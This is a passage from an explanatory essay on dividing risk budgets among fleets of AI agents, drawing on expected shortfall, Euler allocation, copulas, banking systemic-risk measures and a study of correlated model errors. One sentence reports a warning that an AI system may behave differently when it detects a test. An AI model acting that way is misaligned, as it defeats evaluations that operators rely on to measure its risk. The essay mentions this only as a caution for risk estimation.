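For agents this reliable, a limit on ES gives no more information than a limit on average loss. An agent that causes harm in fewer than 1% of months has an ES of exactly 100 times its average loss, here 100 × $8,000. Markov's inequality, an elementary bound on how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, would give the same probabilities as the formula above. ES is more informative for agents that cause small, frequent losses. An agent that wastes $1,000 every month has an ES of $1,000, while 100 times its average loss would be $100,000.

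In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) define an AI system's risk as its expected harm and set a budget for it. They divide this budget among the system's data, hardware and model rather than among agents. Their monitoring system tracks how the AI system interacts with its surroundings, infers how much risk each component contributes, and can restrict a component that uses too much of the budget.

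Expected harms always add up exactly across agents, but this division by component is only approximate, because bad data and a flawed model can together cause a single harmful action. Banerjee and Raju say that the total budget must leave room for this error. They also warn that the whole system can comply while one component exceeds its share, if another leaves enough of its share unused. For a fleet, however, the greater problem is using expected harm as the measure. Expected harm is $0.8 million a month in all three patterns, so the same budget would allow both a fleet that almost never loses more than $5 million in a month and one that sometimes loses $100 million.

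### Dividing a probability of failure

Sometimes one failure is already a disaster, as when a vehicle hits someone or an agent publishes a secret. The operator then cares about the chance that any agent fails, and a simpler bound applies. If agent *i* fails with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then

$$P(\text{at least one agent fails})\le p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n.$$

This is the union bound. Like the ES guarantee, it holds under any dependence between the agents. Adding up the separate probabilities counts each case of a single failure once and each case of several failures more than once, so the sum is never less than the probability of at least one failure.

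For the hundred agents, the union bound on the chance that at least one fails in a month is 80%. The actual chance is 55% with independent failures, 19% with the common shock and 0.8% in the comonotone pattern. The union bound is loosest for the comonotone fleet, which is the one that reaches the ES bound. The chance of any failure and ES rank the fleets in opposite orders, because agents that fail together leave more months with no failure. An operator has to decide whether the first failure or the amount of damage matters more.

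Engineers use the union bound to plan vehicle movements under uncertainty. Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams called the technique risk allocation. A planner takes the permitted probability that anything goes wrong and divides it among the steps of a plan or among several vehicles. The shares can be unequal, so a vehicle that must squeeze past an obstacle might receive most of the allowance, while one crossing open ground needs hardly any.

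In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) apply the idea to AI agents that work in a chain, each starting where the previous one stopped. They define a chain's loss as the largest loss of any agent in it. If the loss measures how close a drone comes to an obstacle, for example, the chain's loss depends on the drone's closest approach in any room. For a risk budget of 10%, they look for a threshold that the chain's loss stays below with a probability of 90%. Each agent receives part of the 10% as its permitted chance of exceeding the threshold.

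The algorithm divides the budget into small pieces and works through the possible chains one agent at a time, keeping the best division it has found for each amount of budget used. In a navigation task with eight agents, it set their allowances at 1.6%, 0%, 1.0%, 2.3%, 1.9%, 1.1%, 0.7% and 1.4%. The second agent needed no allowance because even its largest loss in the sample was below the threshold. On all the test problems, the algorithm chose the same chain as a slower method that examined every chain separately.

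Shabadi and Alur prove that the union bound wastes very little when the agents' losses are independent. With a budget of α and unlimited samples, the error is at most α²/2, or half a percentage point for a budget of 10%. They also simulated correlated losses and found that the approximation was reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 but poor at complete correlation. The bound is still safe when losses are completely correlated, but dividing the budget makes each agent's share stricter than necessary because the agents all exceed their thresholds in the same cases.

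### Estimating a limit from rare failures

The guarantee holds under any dependence between agents, but only if the operator knows each agent's ES. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails in no more than 0.1% of months takes about 3,000 months without a failure, or 250 years for a single agent. Nagaraj and Lee add that old records may be misleading, because harmful actions are rare and attackers keep changing their methods.

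Pooling the records of a hundred similar agents cuts the wait to 30 months, but it brings back the problem of dependence. In the common-shock pattern, a fleet has a 70% chance of running for 30 months without a shock. If it does, its agents would fail about six times in 3,000 agent-months, and the operator would estimate a failure rate of 0.2% instead of 0.8%. The estimated ES figures would sum to about $20 million, while the fleet's actual ES is $51.5 million. The theorem would still hold, but the sum would not bound the fleet's ES because the estimates were too low.

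The size of the loss is just as hard to estimate. *Risk Aggregation and Diversification* (2023) points out that there is always a level of loss beyond which there are no observations. If an agent also had a one-in-10,000 monthly chance of causing a $1 billion loss, its ES would rise by about $10 million, enough to use up the fleet's entire budget. Yet a record of 3,000 months would have a 74% chance of containing no such loss.

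Operators have one advantage over banks because they can run software through thousands of simulated months. But the simulation must include the rare conditions that cause failures, and Nagaraj and Lee warn that an AI system may behave differently if it detects a test.

Sampling also introduces error, and Shabadi and Alur prove a bound on it for their algorithm. For a simple chain of eight agents, with the budget divided into 100 pieces, the bound allows an error of up to 26 percentage points at 95% confidence with 10,000 samples, far more than the 10% budget. Reducing this to one point would take about seven million samples. In their experiments, the error never exceeded a couple of percentage points, but this does not guarantee the same accuracy elsewhere.

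A hard cap on the size of each loss makes the estimates less important. If an agent cannot lose more than $100,000, its ES is at most $100,000 at any failure rate, and a hundred such agents fit a $10 million budget without any estimates. If the operator has good evidence that the agent fails in no more than 0.5% of months, the cap can rise to $200,000. At 0.1% it can rise to $1 million, but the operator then depends on the failure rate being right.

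## Dividing one budget by each agent's contribution to the total

With separate ES limits, the operator protects the fleet by assuming that every agent's worst months coincide. For the hundred agents, that means reserving $80 million for a fleet whose ES may be only $4.0 million. Banks avoid this waste by measuring the risk of the whole portfolio and then dividing that figure among its parts. The usual method, Euler allocation, calculates each part's share by multiplying its size by the rate at which total risk would grow if that part alone became slightly larger. The shares sum exactly to the total. But calculating them requires the joint distribution of losses, so the operator has to know how the agents fail together, which separate limits don't require.

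### Euler's identity

Give each agent *i* a size *u<sub>i</sub>*, where 1 is its present size, so that it loses *u<sub>i</sub>L<sub>i</sub>*. For a purchasing agent, size could be the value of the orders it may place. The fleet's risk is then a function of the sizes:

$$f(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\rho(u_1L_1+\dots+u_nL_n).$$

Suppose that the measure scales in proportion, which is the axiom of positive homogeneity. Multiplying every size by *h* then multiplies the risk by *h*, so *f*(*hu*) = *h f*(*u*). Differentiating both sides with respect to *h* and setting *h* = 1 gives

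$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(u)=f(u).$$

At present sizes every *u<sub>i</sub>* is 1, so the derivatives add up to the fleet's risk, and agent *i*'s Euler share *r<sub>i</sub>* is its derivative. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, points out that, conversely, if a smooth measure does not scale in proportion, its marginal contributions do not add up to the total.

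For the three common measures the derivative has a simple form. Here *S* is the fleet's total loss.

| Measure | Agent *i*'s share | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Cov(*L<sub>i</sub>*, *S*) ÷ sd(*S*) | How closely the agent's loss moves with the fleet's |
| 99% VaR | *E*[*L<sub>i</sub>* given *S* = VaR(*S*)] | The agent's average loss when the fleet loses exactly its VaR |
| 99% ES | *E*[*L<sub>i</sub>* given *A*\*] | The agent's average loss in the fleet's worst 1% of cases |

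An agent's ES share is its average loss over *A*\*, a quantity already used in the proof that ES limits add up. If the agent grows slightly, this average loss counts for slightly more in the total. The set of worst cases may also shift, but this has no first-order effect because *A*\* was already the event with the highest average loss.

These formulas strictly require losses that vary smoothly, but the hundred agents' total loss moves in steps of $1 million, so several kinds of month can tie for the last place in the worst 1%. Averaging over the tied months resolves the ties, and the shares still sum to the total.

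### Two groups with identical records

Suppose 50 of the hundred agents follow the common-shock pattern and the other 50 fail independently. Each agent still has a standalone ES of $0.8 million.

The fleet's worst 1% of months consist of nearly all its shock months. In those months, an average of about 26 shock-prone agents fail. About 0.4 independent agents fail on average, hardly more than in other months. The fleet's ES is about $26.5 million.

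| Measure | Fleet | Share of each shock-prone agent | Share of each independent agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | $2.8 million | $54,000 | $2,800 | 19 |
| 99% VaR | $22 million | $434,000 | $5,900 | 73 |
| 99% ES | $26.5 million | $521,000 | $8,700 | 60 |

The shock-prone group contributes $26.0 million to the fleet's ES and the independent group contributes $0.4 million, a sixtyfold difference per agent. A 1% cut in the shock-prone agents' stakes would lower the fleet's ES by about $260,000, while the same cut for the independent agents would lower it by about $4,000.

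To meet a $10 million budget with equal ES limits, an operator would have to cap every agent's loss at $125,000. With a reliable model of the two groups, the operator could meet the same budget by leaving the independent agents at $1 million and capping only the shock-prone ones, at about $365,000.

VaR is a poor basis for shares. If shocks came in 0.9% of months instead of 1.2%, with ordinary failures making up the difference, the fleet's VaR would drop to $4 million. Ordinary bad months would then determine VaR, so the formula would assign more than two thirds of the total to the independent group. An operator following those shares would restrict the wrong agents. The fleet's ES would fall only to about $23 million, with 97% of it still assigned to the shock-prone group.

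### Marginal expected shortfall in banking

Systemic finance knows the ES share as marginal expected shortfall. Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, start with a bank that wants to divide its ES among its trading desks, and derive each desk's share as its average loss when the bank as a whole does badly. They then apply the same formula one level up, with the banks as the desks and the financial system as the bank. (The better-known CoVaR conditions the other way round, on the distress of one bank.)

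They estimate it crudely, from a firm's average return on the market's worst 5% of days. Together with leverage, this figure helped explain which large firms later had capital shortfalls in the 2009 stress tests, falling share prices and rising credit risk. The firms' own ES and volatility explained little. This supports measuring contributions instead of standalone risk.

This approach transfers only partly to agents. A bank's share price can be observed on a dozen or so bad market days every year, and its behavior on those days gave information about a much worse event. Shocks to the hundred agents are much rarer, and their ordinary bad months provide no evidence of which agents share a trigger.

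### Why these shares and not others

A simpler rule would assign each agent the difference between the fleet's risk with and without it. Tasche reports that, for a smooth, subadditive risk measure that scales in proportion, these amounts never exceed the Euler shares, so their sum can fall short of the total. In the fully independent fleet, removing one agent lowers ES by about $36,500, so the amounts for all 100 agents add up to about $3.65 million, while the fleet's ES is $4.02 million. Scaling the amounts up to match the total corrects the sum but generally loses a more valuable property.

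That property concerns which activity to expand. Let agent *i* earn *m<sub>i</sub>* on average, and let the fleet earn *M* at a risk of *R*. If the operator enlarges the agent by a small fraction *h*, the fleet's earnings per unit of risk become

$$\frac{M+h\,m_i}{R+h\,r_i},$$

which is an improvement exactly when *m<sub>i</sub>*/*r<sub>i</sub>* is greater than *M*/*R*. So an agent that earns more on its Euler share than the fleet earns on its total risk deserves to grow. Any other share would send the wrong signal for some level of earnings, because one could choose *m<sub>i</sub>* so that the agent beats the fleet's ratio by one share and misses it by the other. Tasche proved on this basis that only the Euler shares give the correct signal whatever the parts earn.

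If each agent in the two groups brings in $20,000 a month, each earns 2.5 cents per dollar of standalone ES, so they all look equally attractive. The fleet as a whole earns about 7.5 cents per dollar of its ES. Per dollar of Euler share, the shock-prone agents earn less than 4 cents and the independent agents earn about $2.30. The guarantee holds only for small changes, so an operator planning to double a group should recalculate the shares as the group grows.

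Bauer and Zanjani object that this method takes the risk measure as given. They ask how a profit-maximizing institution should price its business, and find that the best allocation depends crucially on the institutional setting. The regulator's risk measure determines the best allocation when the institution's counterparties are fully insured, but not in general. Likewise, the signal for a fleet of agents is only as good as the choice of 99% ES to measure harm.

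A second argument starts from fairness. In *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, Denault (2001) treats the saving from diversification as earned jointly by the parts and asks how to split it. He requires that no group of parts be charged more than its risk on its own, that parts contributing equally be charged equally, and that a riskless part be credited with exactly its certain value. Under the first condition, no group has a reason to leave. The independent agents, for example, are charged $0.4 million, well below the ES of $2.8 million they would have as a separate fleet.

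ES shares meet this condition by the same argument that shows that ES is subadditive. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Capital Allocation*, Kalkbrener (2005) starts from different axioms, including one that caps each share at the standalone risk. He proves that an allocation satisfying them exists if and only if the risk measure is subadditive and scales in proportion, and that this allocation is unique.

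The fairness case for Euler shares is weaker than it first looks. Buch and Dorfleitner, in *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle*, show that these shares can satisfy the equal-treatment condition for all portfolios only if the risk measure is linear, which would mean ignoring diversification. Two agents might add the same risk to any group they join but receive different shares, because Euler shares depend on how much risk a slight increase in each agent's size would add. Identical agents still receive identical shares, so the failure matters mostly for mixed fleets.

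Csóka and Pintér (2010) prove in *On the impossibility of fair risk allocation* that no method of allocating a coherent risk measure can combine stability against groups leaving, equal treatment, and a monotonicity condition under which an agent's charge doesn't fall when its contributions rise. The signaling argument is therefore a better reason than fairness to use Euler shares.

### Agents that come whole, and risk that grows faster than size

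An operator can shrink a spending limit by 1%, but may have to either deploy a compliance agent or not. For indivisible parts, game theory offers the Shapley value. Imagine the agents joining the fleet one at a time, and charge each the risk it adds on arrival. An agent that joins late usually adds less, so average its charge over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{M\not\ni i}\frac{|M|!\,(n-|M|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\rho(M\cup\{i\})-\rho(M)\big].$$

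Here *M* runs over all groups of agents without *i*, |*M*| is the number of agents in the group, and ρ(*M*) is its risk. The charges in any one order add up to the fleet's risk, so the averages do too.

If each group of fifty is one player, the groups can arrive in only two orders. The independent group adds $2.8 million if it arrives first and $0.4 million if it arrives second, an average of $1.6 million. That is four times its Euler share, because half of the average comes from a fleet without the shock-prone agents. The result would change again if each of the hundred agents counted as a player, so someone has to decide who the players are.

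A hundred players can form 2<sup>100</sup> groups, so in practice one samples the orders in which players join. *A conflict resolution strategy for capital allocation?* describes this difficulty for big banks with millions of trades and proposes shuffling whole trading books instead of single trades, which makes the calculation about a thousand times faster.

The Aumann-Shapley value handles risk that does not scale in proportion. It grows the entire fleet smoothly from nothing to full size and averages each agent's marginal contribution along the way:

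$$\mathrm{AS}_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

Suppose that overloaded reviewers make the fleet's risk equal to the square of its total activity *X*, and that agent *i* contributes activity *x<sub>i</sub>*. The agent's Euler share is its marginal contribution at full size, 2*Xx<sub>i</sub>*, and these shares sum to 2*X*², twice the actual risk. At a fraction *t* of full size, the marginal contribution is 2*tXx<sub>i</sub>*. Its average as *t* goes from 0 to 1 is the Aumann-Shapley share, *Xx<sub>i</sub>*, and these shares sum to the actual risk, *X*². If risk is instead proportional to the fleet's size, each agent's marginal contribution is the same at every size, so the two methods give the same shares.

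Tsanakas (2007), in *To split or not to split*, proposes Aumann-Shapley shares for convex risk measures, the class that Nagaraj and Lee prefer for AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee's objection to proportional scaling therefore rules out Euler shares but not a central budget. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, also uses a convex measure without proportional scaling to price the individual actions of AI agents. Chen regards capital allocation as a complementary tool for whole portfolios.

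### When the fleet changes and the agents do not

Suppose an operator calculates shares for a hundred independent agents. Each receives about $40,000, for a total of $4.0 million, well under the $10 million budget. Then a software update gives all the agents the same weakness, and their failures begin to follow the common-shock pattern. The fleet's ES is now $51.5 million, thirteen times the allocated total and five times the budget. Each agent's correct share has risen to $515,000, although its own record hasn't changed.

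An auditor can check whether an agent is within its ES limit using only that agent's losses. An agent's Euler share also depends on the other agents, so an auditor with access to only one agent cannot tell, even in principle, whether that agent is within its share.

Shares also change in ways that managers find hard to accept. When half of an independent fleet becomes shock-prone, the share of each remaining independent agent falls from $40,000 to $8,700, because the shock-prone agents now account for most of the losses in the fleet's worst months. If the operator then retires the shock-prone half, each remaining agent's share rises to about $57,000, so each needs more than six times as much of the budget even though the fleet has become much safer.

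Guan, Tsanakas and Wang (2023), in *An impossibility theorem on capital allocation*, prove that no reasonable rule avoids this. They require shares that sum to the risk of the total and do not change when another business line is scaled down proportionally. If all the other lines shrink toward zero, line *i*'s share stays the same while the risk of the total approaches line *i*'s standalone risk, so the share must equal that standalone risk. The standalone risks of all the lines must therefore always sum to the risk of the total, which is possible only if the risk measure is the average loss. For the hundred agents, that gives $8,000 each and $0.8 million in total, regardless of the pattern of failures.

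With a subadditive measure, the result holds even if the only requirement is that a line's share not *rise* when another line shrinks. Guan and colleagues add that this instability is one reason insurance practitioners hesitate to use Euler shares. An operator has to choose between shares that reflect diversification and shares that a team controls by its own conduct.

Defenders of central budgets can reply that the operator should recalculate often and hold some of the budget in reserve. Frequent reallocation is feasible in software. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) describes a planner that splits one risk budget among moving agents. When some agents cannot find a route within their shares, the planner calculates the least risk each would need and takes the difference from agents that need less than their shares. It divides the budget by need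 instead of marginal contribution, but it can fix an allocation without increasing the total.

The operator would have trouble finding data from which to recalculate the shares. Loss records don't reveal a shared trigger until the first shock, which is too late to help that month. A list of which agents share a model or a data feed would give earlier warning, if someone could translate it into probabilities. Once a price alert has reached fifty purchasing agents, they can all place their orders before anyone revises a share.

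The right size for the reserve depends on the same unknown. Full protection against a change in dependence takes $76 million on top of the $4.0 million, for a total equal to the $80 million of separate ES limits. A smaller reserve relies on an estimate of how likely the change is. If the operator assigns a 10% probability to the hundred agents already sharing the trigger, the fleet's ES is about $9.6 million, and a reserve of $5.6 million covers the difference.

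### A hundred tail cases

Even with a correct model, the shares are hard to estimate. A simulation of 10,000 months has only 100 months in the worst 1%, and the estimate of an agent's share is its average loss over those 100. In the two-group fleet, a shock-prone agent fails in about 52 of them, give or take 5, so the estimate of its $521,000 share has a standard error of about 10%. An independent agent fails in fewer than one of them on average, so about 42% of the independent agents would receive a share of zero and the rest at least $10,000, although the correct share for each is $8,700.

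The estimates are little better for the fully independent fleet. Each agent should fail in about four of the 100 tail months, with a standard error of two. By chance alone, about nine of the hundred identical agents would receive $10,000 or less, and about five would receive $80,000 or more. If the operator reran the simulation, different agents would receive the larger shares. Tasche cites earlier work that found the same volatility in estimated ES and VaR shares at banks.

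Estimating an independent agent's share to within 10% takes more than a million simulated months. This takes little computation if a formula generates each month, but a lot if each month means running a hundred AI agents. Importance sampling reduces the computation by simulating bad months more often than they occur and giving them less weight. *Estimation of the marginal expected shortfall* (Cai, Einmahl and colleagues, 2013) develops a statistical estimator for very small tail probabilities. An operator can also average over agents believed to be alike, but the estimate then depends heavily on that belief.

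Shares of ES can be negative. *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018), which adapts Euler allocation to the Basel rules for market risk, notes that this can happen when parts of a portfolio hedge each other. An agent that recovers money when others overspend could also have a negative share, which would count as a credit. It would lose that credit if it ran on the same faulty model as the others.

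### A proposal for AI systems

Delegation Risk Framework's *Euler Allocation* proposes applying Euler shares directly to AI systems. The page is part of a website that Ozzie Gooen wrote over a few days with substantial help from the AI model Claude. The site's *About This Site* page describes the material as exploratory, the numbers as illustrative, and the framework as untested at scale.

In its worked example, a board accepts $10 million of risk a year. Research and engineering receive $4 million each, and operations receives $2 million. Engineering passes $2 million to code generation, which divides it among a coordinator ($500,000), a code generator ($800,000), a verifier ($400,000) and a human gate ($300,000). Dividing a budget in stages like this is mathematically sound. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) confirms that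 dividing a bank's ES among its units, and then each unit's share among its parts, gives the same result as dividing it directly among the parts.

But the amounts in the example are not Euler shares, because calculating those requires a joint distribution of the components' losses, and the example has none. Delegation Risk Framework's *Exposure Cascade* passes $5 million down from a board to 200 employees in the same way, with each level choosing how much to keep. Setting these budgets by judgment may be sensible, but they add up to the total because someone chose amounts that do.

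The site uses "CoVaR", normally the name of a systemic risk measure, to mean component VaR, which is a part's share of the portfolio's VaR. Its formula multiplies VaR by a coefficient based on covariance. In the two-group fleet, this would assign the independent agents $1.1 million of the $22 million VaR, but their actual Euler share is $0.3 million.

The site acknowledges that AI lacks a risk measure that scales proportionally and changes smoothly. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, for instance, sort systems into tiers. Part of the difficulty is that the site suggests using the probability of harm, which stays the same when every loss doubles in size. By Euler's theorem, the marginal contributions then sum to zero. The expected shortfall of monetary losses is better in both scaling and smoothness, as long as doubling a deployment doubles its losses.

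The Delegation Risk Framework site uses expected cost, the probability of each harm times its damage, for its main calculations. In an example with a $2,000 monthly budget, a summarizer accounts for $150, a code deployer for $1,100 and a coordinator for $520. Adding a verifier that catches 99% of malicious code supposedly cuts the total from $1,770 to $671, but the lower figure omits $1,000 for buggy code, which the verifier is not said to catch. Expected cost scales proportionally and is easy to divide, because each component's Euler share is its own expected cost. But like Banerjee and Raju's budget of expected harm, it cannot show whether failures depend on one another, even though the site's *How Sections Connect* warns that verification layers assumed to be independent can fail together.

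## Measuring how often agents fail together

Calculating Euler shares, reserves and fleet-wide ES requires a joint distribution of the agents' losses, which the examples so far have assumed. On one view, estimating this distribution matters more than anything else, because a budget is only as good as the operator's knowledge of how often agents suffer extreme losses together. Much of the research on systemic risk since 2008 starts from this view, and researchers now also count joint failures of AI models directly. A good estimate would let the operator of a hundred independent agents reserve $4.0 million instead of $80 million, but a bad one could leave the operator with that $4.0 million against a $51.5 million risk.

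### Copulas and tail dependence

A copula describes how losses depend on each other, apart from how large each tends to be. To obtain one for two agents with losses *X* and *Y*, replace each loss with its rank. If *F* is the distribution function of *X*, then *U* = *F*(*X*) is the probability that the agent would lose no more than it did. When losses vary smoothly, *U* ranges evenly from 0 to 1 for every agent, careful or reckless. The same step turns *Y*, with distribution function *G*, into *V*. Only the dependence is left, and the copula records it:

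$$C(u,v)=P(U\le u,\;V\le v).$$

*Measuring and Analysing Marginal Systemic Risk Contribution using CoVaR* (Hakwa, Jäger-Ambrożewicz and Rüdiger, 2012) uses Sklar's theorem, which states that every joint distribution of two variables has the form *C*(*F*(*x*), *G*(*y*)). For two agents' losses, *F* and *G* are the individual loss distributions, and the copula *C*(*u*, *v*) describes how the losses depend on each other. An operator can therefore estimate each agent's loss distribution from that agent's record and choose the copula separately. The copula is *uv* if the losses are independent and the smaller of *u* and *v* if they are comonotone, meaning they rise and fall together.

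The tail-dependence coefficient measures what the copula implies for extremes. It is the chance that one agent has an extreme loss given that the other has one, in the limit of ever more extreme losses:

$$\lambda=\lim_{\alpha\to1}P(V>\alpha\mid U>\alpha).$$

The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which gives the losses the same dependence as two normal variables with correlation ρ. Vasicek's loan model uses it. Its coefficient is

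$$\lambda=2\lim_{x\to\infty}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(x\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}\right)\right].$$

Unless ρ equals one, the argument of Φ grows without limit and λ is zero, so even at a correlation of 0.95, sufficiently extreme losses are almost independent.

The t copula comes from multiplying both normal variables by the same random factor. When that factor is large, both become extreme at once, much as in a common shock. A second parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how often this happens, with more large factors at low ν. Writing *t*<sub>ν+1</sub> for the distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom, the coefficient is

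$$\lambda=2-2\,t_{\nu+1}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right).$$

With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the square root is 1.29 and λ is about 0.25. The two copulas have the same correlation but differ more as the losses become rarer.

| How rare the extreme loss is | Chance that the second agent has one too, Gaussian | Same, t with ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% |
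| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

Using a Gaussian copula with a fixed correlation thus assumes that agents become more independent as they become more reliable. That seems wrong for agents that share a flaw, since fixing their unrelated bugs leaves the flaw as the main remaining cause of failure. But ordinary records can hardly settle which copula is right. In 1,000 months, the first agent has about ten 1-in-100 losses. The second agent has one in the same month about 1.3 times on average under the Gaussian copula and 2.9 times under the t copula. Chance could easily produce a count near either number, whichever copula is right.

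The limit has no meaning for agents that lose either nothing or $1 million, because no loss exceeds $1 million. The nearest equivalent is the chance that a second agent fails if the first has failed, which is about 38% with the common shock.

### The Gaussian copula and mortgage securities

Before 2008, banks pooled mortgages and mortgage bonds and sold claims on the pools in layers called tranches. The junior tranches absorbed the first defaults, so the senior ones lost money only if a large share of the pool defaulted. The value of the senior tranches therefore depended almost entirely on how likely many loans were to default together. In 2000, David X. Li published a way to model joint defaults with a Gaussian copula. It became a standard tool for pricing these claims, often with a single correlation for every pair of loans.

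In the related market for pools of corporate debt, traders had to enter different correlations to match the prices of different tranches of the same pool, which was a warning that something was wrong. Then house prices fell across the United States, borrowers defaulted together, and senior tranches with top credit ratings lost heavily.

The missing tail dependence was only part of the trouble. The default rates and correlations that people put into the formula came largely from years of rising house prices. A t copula fitted to the same years would have had the same bad inputs. An operator who estimates dependence between agents from a period without a shared failure has much the same problem.

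### CoVaR and SRISK

Regulators also wanted to know how much one bank's distress threatens the others. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed CoVaR, the VaR of the whole system given that one bank is in distress. A bank's contribution, ΔCoVaR, is the difference between that figure and the system's VaR when the bank is in a normal state. They defined distress as a loss exactly equal to the bank's own VaR. Giulio Girardi and Tolga Ergün later changed this to a loss of at least the VaR.

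The change looks minor, but Mainik and Schaanning (2012) show in *On dependence consistency of CoVaR and some other systemic risk measures* that it decides whether CoVaR rises with dependence. Let the bank and the system both have standard normal losses with correlation ρ. Under the first definition, with both levels at 99%,

$$\mathrm{CoVaR}=2.33\left(\rho+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\right).$$

This rises from 2.33 at zero correlation to 3.29 at ρ = 0.71, then falls back to 2.33 at perfect correlation, the same value as for a bank with no connection to the system. It falls because fixing the bank's loss at a single value also constrains the system's loss when the two are closely linked. If they are perfectly correlated, the system must be at its own 99th percentile, the mildest of its worst 1% of outcomes.

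Under the second definition, the bank may be anywhere in its worst 1%, and so may the system. CoVaR then rises from 2.33 to 3.72. It always rises with dependence, because the system's distribution given the bank's distress is

$$P(V\le v\mid U\ge\alpha)=\frac{v-C(\alpha,v)}{1-\alpha}.$$

Stronger dependence makes *C*(α, *v*) larger, which lowers the chance that the system's loss stays below any given level and so raises CoVaR. In ten million simulated draws at ρ = 0.9, the system's loss exceeded the first kind of CoVaR in 8.8% of the cases in which the bank was in distress, and the second kind in 0.98%. The intended rate was 1%.

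Neither version works unchanged for the hundred agents. Each agent's 99% VaR is zero, so a loss "exactly equal to VaR" means the agent did not fail, and a loss "of at least VaR" occurs every month. The operator should instead condition on the agent's failure. Given that a particular agent has failed, the fleet's 99% VaR is $4 million in the independent pattern, just over $60 million with the common shock and $100 million in the comonotone pattern. This measure ranks the fleets correctly, unlike their ordinary 99% VaR.

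SRISK, which the economists Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed, conditions the other way round, on a severe fall in the whole market, as marginal expected shortfall does. It estimates how much capital a firm would then lack. For a firm with debt *D* and equity *W*, a required capital share *k*, and an expected fall in equity of a fraction *d* during the crisis,

$$\mathrm{SRISK}=kD-(1-k)\,W(1-d).$$

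A bank with $90 billion of debt, $10 billion of equity and a capital requirement of 8% would be $2.6 billion short if its equity halved. Similarly, a fleet of agents with a $10 million reserve and an expected loss of $50 million in a shock would be $40 million short. But agents have no share price from which to estimate that loss, so someone has to estimate it by observing their failures.

### Sixty-seven models on the same problems

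*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) reports how often every model in a pool gets the same question wrong. A system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, cannot be right in those cases. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 down to small open models, on 330 mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model was wrong on 16.4%, so no other model had the right answer for nearly a third of its errors.

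Chen then fitted three copulas to the models' error rates and to how often pairs of models erred together, and used each copula to calculate how often all the models would err together.

| Source of the figure | All 67 models wrong |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, one correlation for all pairs | 2.1% |
| Gaussian copula, a separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% |
| Clayton copula, which has tail dependence | 2.6% |
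| Observed | 5.2% |

The observed rate is about 2.5 times the first prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. In random subsets of the 67 models, the ratio of observed to predicted rates rose steadily with subset size, from 1.0 for pairs, which the copula fits by construction, to 2.5 for the full pool. Testing agents only in pairs can therefore lead to underestimates of how often agents in a large deployment fail together.

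A common cause would explain the pattern. Suppose a share π of questions defeats every model, and on the others each of *m* models errs independently with probability *a*. The all-wrong rate is then

$$\beta(m)=\pi+(1-\pi)\,a^m.$$

As the pool grows, this rate falls toward π, whereas under a Gaussian copula with a correlation below one it falls to zero. The Clayton result shows that tail dependence is not enough to remove this difference, because the tail-dependence coefficient also describes only pairs.

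Wrong reference answers could produce the same pattern, because all 67 models appear to fail any problem whose reference answer is wrong. The copulas predict seven to nine problems that every model fails, so eight to ten faulty problems among the 330 would account for the whole excess. Chen's programming test is less exposed to this error because it kept only problems whose reference solution passed the grader. In that test, all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 problems, 3.1 times the one-correlation prediction. With so few such problems, the 90% interval for this ratio is wide, from 1.5 to 6.2, but it excludes 1.

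The format of a test also affects how often models fail together. On multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, 52 models were never all wrong on any of 130 questions. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, 18 models were all wrong on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. Some of the difference must come from the smaller pool, since 18 models are more likely to be all wrong than 52. But with four options, some model will usually guess right, and agents that write their own orders and commands have no options to guess from.

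An earlier version of Chen's analysis reported a gap of 32 times instead of 2.5 because it used the wrong correlation for the normal scores inside the copula. It used 0.53, the ordinary correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results, instead of the tetrachoric correlation, 0.78. The same mistake is easy to make with the hundred agents. With the common shock, their losses have a correlation of 0.37, but the normal scores in a Gaussian copula must have a correlation of 0.81 to produce the same rate of joint failure. Vasicek's formula gives a fleet VaR of about $11 million with 0.37 and more than twice that with 0.81.

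### What pairs cannot show

A better correlation measure would not have solved the problem, because pairwise figures do not determine the all-wrong rate. Chen proves this with three models, each wrong half the time, in two cases. In the first, either none is wrong (probability 1/4) or two are, chosen at random (3/4). In the second, either one is wrong, chosen at random (3/4), or all three are (1/4). In both cases, any two models are both wrong with probability 1/4, as if they were independent. Yet the chance that all three are wrong is zero in the first case and 1/4 in the second. Statisticians have long known this, as Chen acknowledges, but people who combine AI models still commonly report pairwise correlation.

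For a risk budget, the error can go in either direction. The table compares the hundred agents with the common shock to a fleet whose failures follow a Gaussian copula with the same failure rate and the same rate of joint failure for every pair. The last column gives the values possible under any failure pattern with those two rates.

| | Common shock | Gaussian copula | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
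| 99% VaR | $45 million | $24 million | $1 million to $55 million |
| 99% ES | $51.5 million | $48 million | $31 million to $55 million |
| Chance of losing over $40 million | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0% to 1.8% |
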